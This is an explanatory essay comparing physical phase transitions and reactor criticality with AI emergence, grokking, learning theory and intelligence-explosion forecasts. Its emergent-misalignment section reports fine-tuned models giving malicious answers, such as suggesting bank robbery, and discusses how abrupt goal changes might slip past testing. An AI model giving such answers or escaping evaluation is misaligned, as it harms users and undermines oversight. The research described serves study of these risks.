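The change can still be extremely steep. Suppose N atoms must all be in phase A or all in phase B, and the odds of B are e^(Nx), where x is how far the control parameter has passed the transition point. The probability of B is then 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)), which rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by 4.4/N. That increase is 0.044 for 100 atoms but only 4.4 × 10⁻²² for 10²² atoms, so small that the change would look like a jump in any experiment.

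A steep curve for a system of one size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. Physicists also check that the curve gets steeper as the system grows. Some transitions have early warning signs. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) studies the point at which a network of linked nodes becomes connected or falls apart. It shows that the network's susceptibility, which in physics measures how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance, rises steeply as the network approaches that point.

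### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger models did much better.

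Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it earns the mark with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

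When a task takes several steps, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden gain on the whole task. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports an example. Across 19 models, scores on a Korean reasoning test stayed near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and rose sharply above that. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' performance on every step except the last, a simple division. It probably failed there because errors from earlier steps had accumulated.

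But some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, the error of their predictions during training, instead of their size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. This was also true with continuous measures in place of accuracy, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer.

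These findings are compatible, since a smooth measure can stay flat for a while before it starts to rise. Such a bend is more like the magnetization of iron than the boiling of water. To show that the bend was a phase transition, researchers would have to find that it got sharper as some measure of size increased. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, still says that the 2022 paper made "phase transition" more than a metaphor for language models. But the 2022 definition has no order parameter and no limit of infinite size, and a gradual improvement that nobody predicted can meet it if someone scores the results against a pass mark.

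In 2026 the dispute is partly about terminology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that a jump from below a task's baseline to above it matters in practice, even on a continuous scale. That is a good reason to care about thresholds, but it doesn't make them phase transitions.

### Grokking

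Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has memorized its training data. The standard example is addition on a clock face with a fixed number of hours. With 97 hours, 50 + 60 gives 13, and there are 9,409 possible sums. Researchers train a small network on some of these sums and test it on the rest. In experiments that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022, the network soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others for thousands of training steps, then quite suddenly learned to do those as well.

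The change is less sudden inside the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that such a network adds by turning the numbers into waves, and they found measures of progress that change continuously. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the late jump as the moment when this structure becomes usable by the part of the network that produces the answer.

Researchers have described grokking as a first-order transition, as a continuous one, and as the slow relaxation of a glass. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tried to test the language of phase transitions properly. They needed a physicist's three ingredients:

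- The size of the system was p, the number of hours on the clock.
- The control parameter was the share of the sums used for training.
- The order parameter compared the variation in the network's activations along its five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. It is high when the activations are well organized.

They trained 50 networks for each of 13 values of p and ten training shares. As p grew, the order parameter changed more steeply, and at about the same training share. They then calculated

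U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages over the 50 networks. At a phase transition, U should be the same for every size, so the curves for different sizes should cross at one point. They crossed at a share of about 39%, or about 42% in a finer test with larger values of p.

If the change is gradual, the variation between networks should level off as p grows. A formula in which the variation keeps growing fitted better than one in which it levels off, by odds of about 4,400 to 1 on the usual interpretation of the score. But the finer test used only six values of p, and the competing formula was the simplest one that levels off. Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition was first-order or continuous.

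They measured networks at the end of training, so they found a sharp boundary between shares of data that do and don't lead to an organized solution. This doesn't explain why a single network improves suddenly after a long delay, which is the behavior that made grokking famous. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law for the length of that delay to 384 combinations of training settings, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on it. As of 2026, researchers agree that grokking happens and can partly predict when, but they have no agreed theory of it as a phase transition.

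### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, the head attends to the word after the earlier "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely to come next. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each word with the word before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) into training. In the same window, models get much better at using earlier parts of a text, and the loss briefly falls faster. The researchers called this a phase change, "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting".

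Correlation does not establish causation, so the researchers also altered the network to make induction heads easier to form. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the transition then came earlier in deeper models, and one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop.

The suddenness has a simpler explanation than melting. Suppose a circuit needs two parts, with strengths a and b, and its output is ab. If training reduces the loss ½(1 − ab)², a increases at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so both grow slowly while they are small. If both start at 0.01, the output takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% of its target and another 2.2 to reach 90%. If b is instead fixed at 1, the initial plateau disappears, and the output reaches 10% after 0.1 units and 90% after 2.3.

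Experiments on real induction heads fit this picture. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that when researchers forced one second-layer head to behave like an induction head from the start, a smoother curve replaced the usual sudden change. The weaker they made the forced head, the more of the plateau returned. In a simplified model, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the network to 19 numbers and finds that three of them alone produce nearly the same sudden drop in loss. A network can change suddenly because a few of its parts are useless without each other, whereas ice needs an enormous number of molecules to melt sharply.

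### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, derives transitions from the mathematics of learning. In physics, a system's free energy is −kT log Σe^(−E/kT), where the sum covers all its arrangements. A Bayesian learner with n examples gives each setting w of a network's weights a probability proportional to e^(−nL(w)) times its starting probability φ(w), where L is the average loss per example. Its free energy is

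F = −log ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

This has the same form, with the loss as the energy and n in place of 1/kT, so adding data is like cooling. The learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest shrinks as ε^λ. For instance, if the loss is w², w must be within √ε of zero, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, λ is only ¼. With n examples, losses that differ by less than 1/n are hard to distinguish. The weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest take up a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

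Now compare two solutions. Solution A is simple and slightly inaccurate. Solution B has a loss that is 0.01 lower but a λ that is 10 higher. The difference between their free energies is

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 10 log n.

It is zero when n is about 9,100.

| Examples, n | F_A − F_B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −35.2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 8,500 | −5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9,000 | −1.1 | 26% |
| 9,118 | 0 | 50% |
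| 9,500 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 99.96% |

The learner switches from one solution to the other within a few hundred examples, although neither solution changes. The exact timing of the switch depends on smaller terms that the formula leaves out. For example, a constant difference of 5 against B would delay it by about 560 examples.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network that represents six features in two dimensions. One of its solutions arranges five features as a pentagon and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will give more probability to the pentagon when it has little data and to the hexagon when it has more, and sampling from those probabilities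 confirmed this.

Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts a single set of weights over time, often on a fixed set of data. Chen and colleagues found that such training also moved in sudden steps from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones, and they conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each step.

A difference in free energy shows which solution is preferred, but not how long a network will take to reach it. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, yet diamonds last because a large energy barrier separates the two. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether free-energy differences predict when networks switch solutions, and found mixed evidence. Researchers still lack a reliable way to estimate the barriers between a network's solutions. The theory mathematically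 derives a phase transition, but for an idealized learner.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a particular task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened in about 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

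Other narrow faults have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

Several researchers have looked for a phase transition as models become misaligned during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Edward Turner and colleagues trained only one small component added to a frozen model and found that the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch defined several order parameters in plain English to track how the model's answers changed. The behaviour changed well after the training signal peaked. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and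 deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the internal transition. They alternated between risky and safe financial advice while training Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and measured how sharply the path of the added component turned. They saw one spike, near step 200, but it didn't coincide with the misalignment and didn't recur in later rounds. The model did become misaligned, and it seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, but this apparent recovery mostly disappeared when the good answers weren't longer than the bad ones. The study used one model and one main dataset, so the earlier result may hold elsewhere, but the transition isn't a dependable sign of misalignment.

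Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for a threshold in size. They fine-tuned each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, stayed aligned until step 8 of 40, by which point it had learned at least 93% of the task.

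The threshold in size depends partly on the definition of "consistent", which required a model to show a statistically significant difference in both runs. On a ten-point scale, Qwen3-235B worsened by 1.02 and 1.21 points and met the definition. Llama-3.1-70B worsened by 0.99 and 2.06 points and did not, because only its second result was significant, even though the smaller model worsened more on average. The correlation with size is real (0.67), but these figures don't show a sharp boundary at 200 billion parameters.

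The result also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models scored worse on alignment, though some of the test questions were about safety and harm. Turner and colleagues had already used narrow training to make a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40% of the time.

### Would a change of goals give any warning?

In the alignment argument, a series of increasingly capable models is like cooling water. A person who had never seen ice could study water at 20°C and at 5°C without learning that it freezes. Likewise, if a system's goals change abruptly at some level of ability, every model below that level could pass its tests, and developers would discover the change only in a model that was already dangerous.

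The worked example from singular learning theory shows how a sudden change can be predictable. At 5,000 examples, solution B has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so someone sampling the learner's behaviour would almost certainly not see it. But anyone who knew the loss and λ of both solutions could have calculated the switch in advance. Predicting a sudden change therefore depends on whether people know what the alternatives are and can measure them.

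The experiments on insecure code come closest to the feared case. A developer who had tested only small models this way would have found little sign of the problem. Training those models on bad advice would have revealed it, so the developer's mistake would have been to rely on a single kind of test. The experiments also differ from the argument in that the models became misaligned because researchers trained them on bad data, not simply because they had become more capable.

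The usual reply is that smoother measures show a change coming, and Wang and colleagues have good evidence for this. They found a feature in GPT-4o's activations, which they call a toxic persona, and strengthening it makes the model give malicious answers. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their test of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers added a misaligned pattern to an untouched model's activations in increasing amounts. The share of misaligned answers rose steeply but did not jump, going from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%.

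Some of the harm is predictable before fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far the original model's activations for each test prompt were from its activations for the bad training data. Prompts closer to that data tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. The distance helps to predict which prompts will bring out bad answers, but not when in training those answers will start.

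Other warning signs are less convincing. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model fine-tuned on bad medical data started making up facts before it gave malicious answers. They report that the made-up facts appeared 18 to 22 checkpoints earlier, with a checkpoint every two steps. But they also say the malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, which leaves room for a lead of only about seven checkpoints. When they fine-tuned on bad mathematics instead, the model made up facts but hardly ever became malicious, so the signal would have been a false alarm.

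The reply is also easier to make in hindsight. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which finer score to use because the tasks had right answers, but Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by comparing models before and after they became misaligned. It was also among the 100 features that rose most on the training data alone, so an investigator might have noticed it without knowing what to look for. Even a real warning may not show how near the danger is. The feature was already more active at 5% bad data for both code and health advice, but misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and only at 75% for code.

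## Critical mass and the intelligence explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing compared the neutron to an idea presented to a mind. He thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that such an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few supercritical minds one idea can grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

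Turing was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Writers on alignment now ask a version of his question about AI research, where AI systems already help build their successors. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, people may have very little time to find and correct a new system's faults.

### The multiplication factor

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some split other nuclei, while the rest escape from the pile or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If 36% of neutrons split another nucleus, k is 2.5 × 0.36 = 0.9, and if 44% do, k is 1.1.

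With k = 0.9, one neutron leads to ten in all, counting itself:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

With k = 1.1, the fiftieth generation has 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, neutrons, and the number keeps rising. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them because it has less surface for its volume. Adding material can therefore raise k from just below 1 to just above it.

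### From Good to the first reactor

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, argued in 1965 that machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

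The argument includes no estimate of how much better each machine would be than the last. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches two units. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, starts from Good's argument and treats the size of these gains as an open problem.

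In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky used the example of the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium at a steady pace. When the team withdrew the last control rod that December, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, rose to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons began to double about every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that there is likewise a huge difference between an AI improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. He used the analogy to argue that a small change in ability can turn slow progress into runaway progress.

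How fast the reaction in the pile grows depends on the length of a generation as well as on k. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in ln 2/ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations. For that to take two minutes, each generation must last about a tenth of a second. If a generation of AI systems lasted three months, doubling at the same k would take almost 290 years. For AI research to run away within a few years, either k has to be well above 1 or the generations have to be very short.

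Most neutrons in a graphite pile go on to split another nucleus within about a thousandth of a second. Fewer than 1% appear several seconds late, but they raise the average time between generations to a tenth of a second. Without them, the reaction in Fermi's pile would have doubled about once a second, which would have been very hard to control by hand. AI research may also depend on slow steps, such as training a new model.

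### A growth model for AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a growth model instead of a pile. Its main parameter, r, measures the returns to research on software, which here means the algorithms and training methods but not the chips. If the total research effort so far doubles, the quality of the software doubles r times. In a simple version of the model,

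S = C^r and dC/dt = S,

where S is the quality of the software and C is the total research effort so far. The second equation assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. It follows that each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

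| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

The threshold is at r = 1. Above it, progress speeds up without any increase in chips or human researchers. With r = 2, the equations imply infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so they must stop being true before then.

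The parameter r plays much the same role as k, but for percentage improvements instead of neutrons. Software that is 1% better does 1% more research, which makes it another r% better, and so on. With r = 0.9, an outside idea that improves the software by 1% eventually leaves it about 10% better than it would have been, the same tenfold multiplication as in the pile with k = 0.9.

But the chain reaction in a subcritical pile dies out, whereas software with r below 1 keeps improving, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Crossing the threshold also makes little difference at first. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes about 6.2 months when r is 0.95 and 5.8 months when r is 1.05. In this model, a small change in r still separates slow progress from runaway progress, but only after many doublings.

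### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, whereas splitting one nucleus doesn't make the next one harder to split, at least until the fuel runs low. The growth model already allows for this difference. With r = 1, each doubling of the software requires twice as much total effort as the last, and with r = 0.5 it requires four times as much.

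The simple equations leave out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. Suppose that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiments. If the supply of experiments is fixed, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 41%, and r has to exceed 2 before progress runs away. The limit is stricter if nothing can replace experiments. If they take up half of the research time, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. But better software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would loosen the limit.

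Some ideas also work only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If companies credit all of that gain to better software, they will overestimate how much progress they could make with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for computing power to grow much. Davidson is guessing about unpublished practices, and asks companies to release the data that would test the guess.

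The multiplication factor may also change as the process runs. Reactor designers usually arrange for k to fall as the reactor heats up. In AI research, r would fall if software approached the best that anyone could write. But the feedback could get stronger as AI systems take over tasks that people still do.

### Estimates of the returns

In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. That range covers outcomes from rapidly slowing progress to an explosion faster than any in the table.

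*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides the feedback into two parts. More capable AI systems can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks they already do. In this model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent AI progress and ran the model many times with values from the plausible ranges. Capability was probably improving fast enough, but efficiency's rate of improvement was close to the threshold, and acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs.

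The 49% reflects both uncertainty about the inputs and the assumptions of one model. It is a good reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it gives almost no indication of whether one would happen.

### Measured speed-ups

Researchers can also measure how much AI is speeding up AI research now. Asking researchers for their own estimates is the easiest method but one of the least reliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff for relying on such estimates, and for its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

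METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. On this scale, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

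Other analyses of the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

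The estimate was higher than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In reports on its new models, Anthropic had given figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

Anthropic's speed-up has a plausible rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing comment thread, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic, whose change came in late 2025, might simply have adopted the same training method later. In that case, its progress would have doubled in speed once and then continued at a steady rate. METR's view that AI is responsible for most of the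 current speed-up counts against this explanation, but its reasons are redacted.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled the overall rate of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If software normally accounts for half of it, and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, software progress must be three times as fast to double the total. If software normally accounts for two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of 2 to 3 times.

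Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. After several months of faster progress, the easier ideas have also been used up, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but this agreement is weak evidence because people judge their own speed badly.

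AI could double the pace of research without starting a runaway process, so a speed-up of 1.9 is not an estimate of r. Similarly, a pile with k = 0.9 and a steady source of neutrons settles at ten times the level of the source, and doubling the source doubles that level while the pile stays subcritical. Better evidence of a runaway process would be a speed-up that kept growing while computing power and the number of researchers grew at their usual rates.

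A factor of 2 does matter under Anthropic's safety policy, which, as Cotra explains, has a threshold for progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Nothing special happens at 2, unlike at k = 1, so a company at 1.97 needs much the same precautions as one at 2.03.

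### Patel and Erdil

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a much shorter forecast for superintelligence. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He now thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. They would then match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

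Patel cites METR's result and figures from the companies. Anthropic says Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest users of coding agents among researchers raised their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. But this spending is an input to research and doesn't show how much progress results.

The main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of their own. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research because AI companies mostly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand their subject. Persistence and wide knowledge may be enough to find such methods.

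AI work in mathematics is a better analogy for automated AI research than a reactor is, because the same kind of AI system does both. However, checking a formal proof takes little computing power, while testing a new training method can take a large experiment, and methods that work in small models may not work in large ones. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence about how much a shortage of computing power will slow AI research.

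Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that a fixed pool of chips and data can sustain a feedback loop long enough to yield gains such as ten years of progress in six months. His view has moved closer to Patel's since 2025, when he told Patel in an interview that human-level AI was another three decades away.

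The growth model shows why the length of the loop matters so much. Suppose that software starts by doubling every six months, so ten years of progress is 20 doublings. Fitting them into six months would require a doubling about every nine days. The software would have to improve about 60-million-fold to reach that pace if r = 1.2, but only about 400-fold if r = 2. Patel and Erdil can therefore agree that AI is speeding up research today and still disagree about whether the returns are high enough, for long enough, to cause an explosion.

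Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Christiano, whose ravine analogy offered some reassurance about corrigible systems, is now more worried about the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down.

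### What the reactor still contributes

None of these forecasts depends on the reactor analogy. The growth model has its own threshold, and all the evidence about whether AI research will cross it comes from AI research, so a reader can follow the whole dispute without knowing any nuclear physics. On the last of the five questions, the reactor analogy does about as badly as the hologram analogy did after Willshaw proposed his net.

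The analogy can also mislead people about what they would see near the threshold. A pile just below critical size soon behaves very differently from one just above it, because so many generations of neutrons pass in a minute. For years, AI research just below r = 1 would look almost the same as AI research just above it, and even the slower progress might be too fast for people to manage safely.

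The history of the first reactor is more useful than the image of an explosion, because Fermi's team knew the threshold was coming. As they added layers, they measured how much the pile multiplied the neutrons entering it. That multiple, 1/(1 − k), rises from 2 at k = 0.5 to 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Its reciprocal falls to zero at the critical point, so the team could plot the reciprocal after each new layer and predict which layer would make the pile critical.

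Nobody can yet make an equivalent plot for AI research. An outside observer would need regular figures on how much each company's software improves and how much labour and computing power the improvement took. The rate of efficiency progress seems the best figure to start with, because in Tadepalli's model it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.
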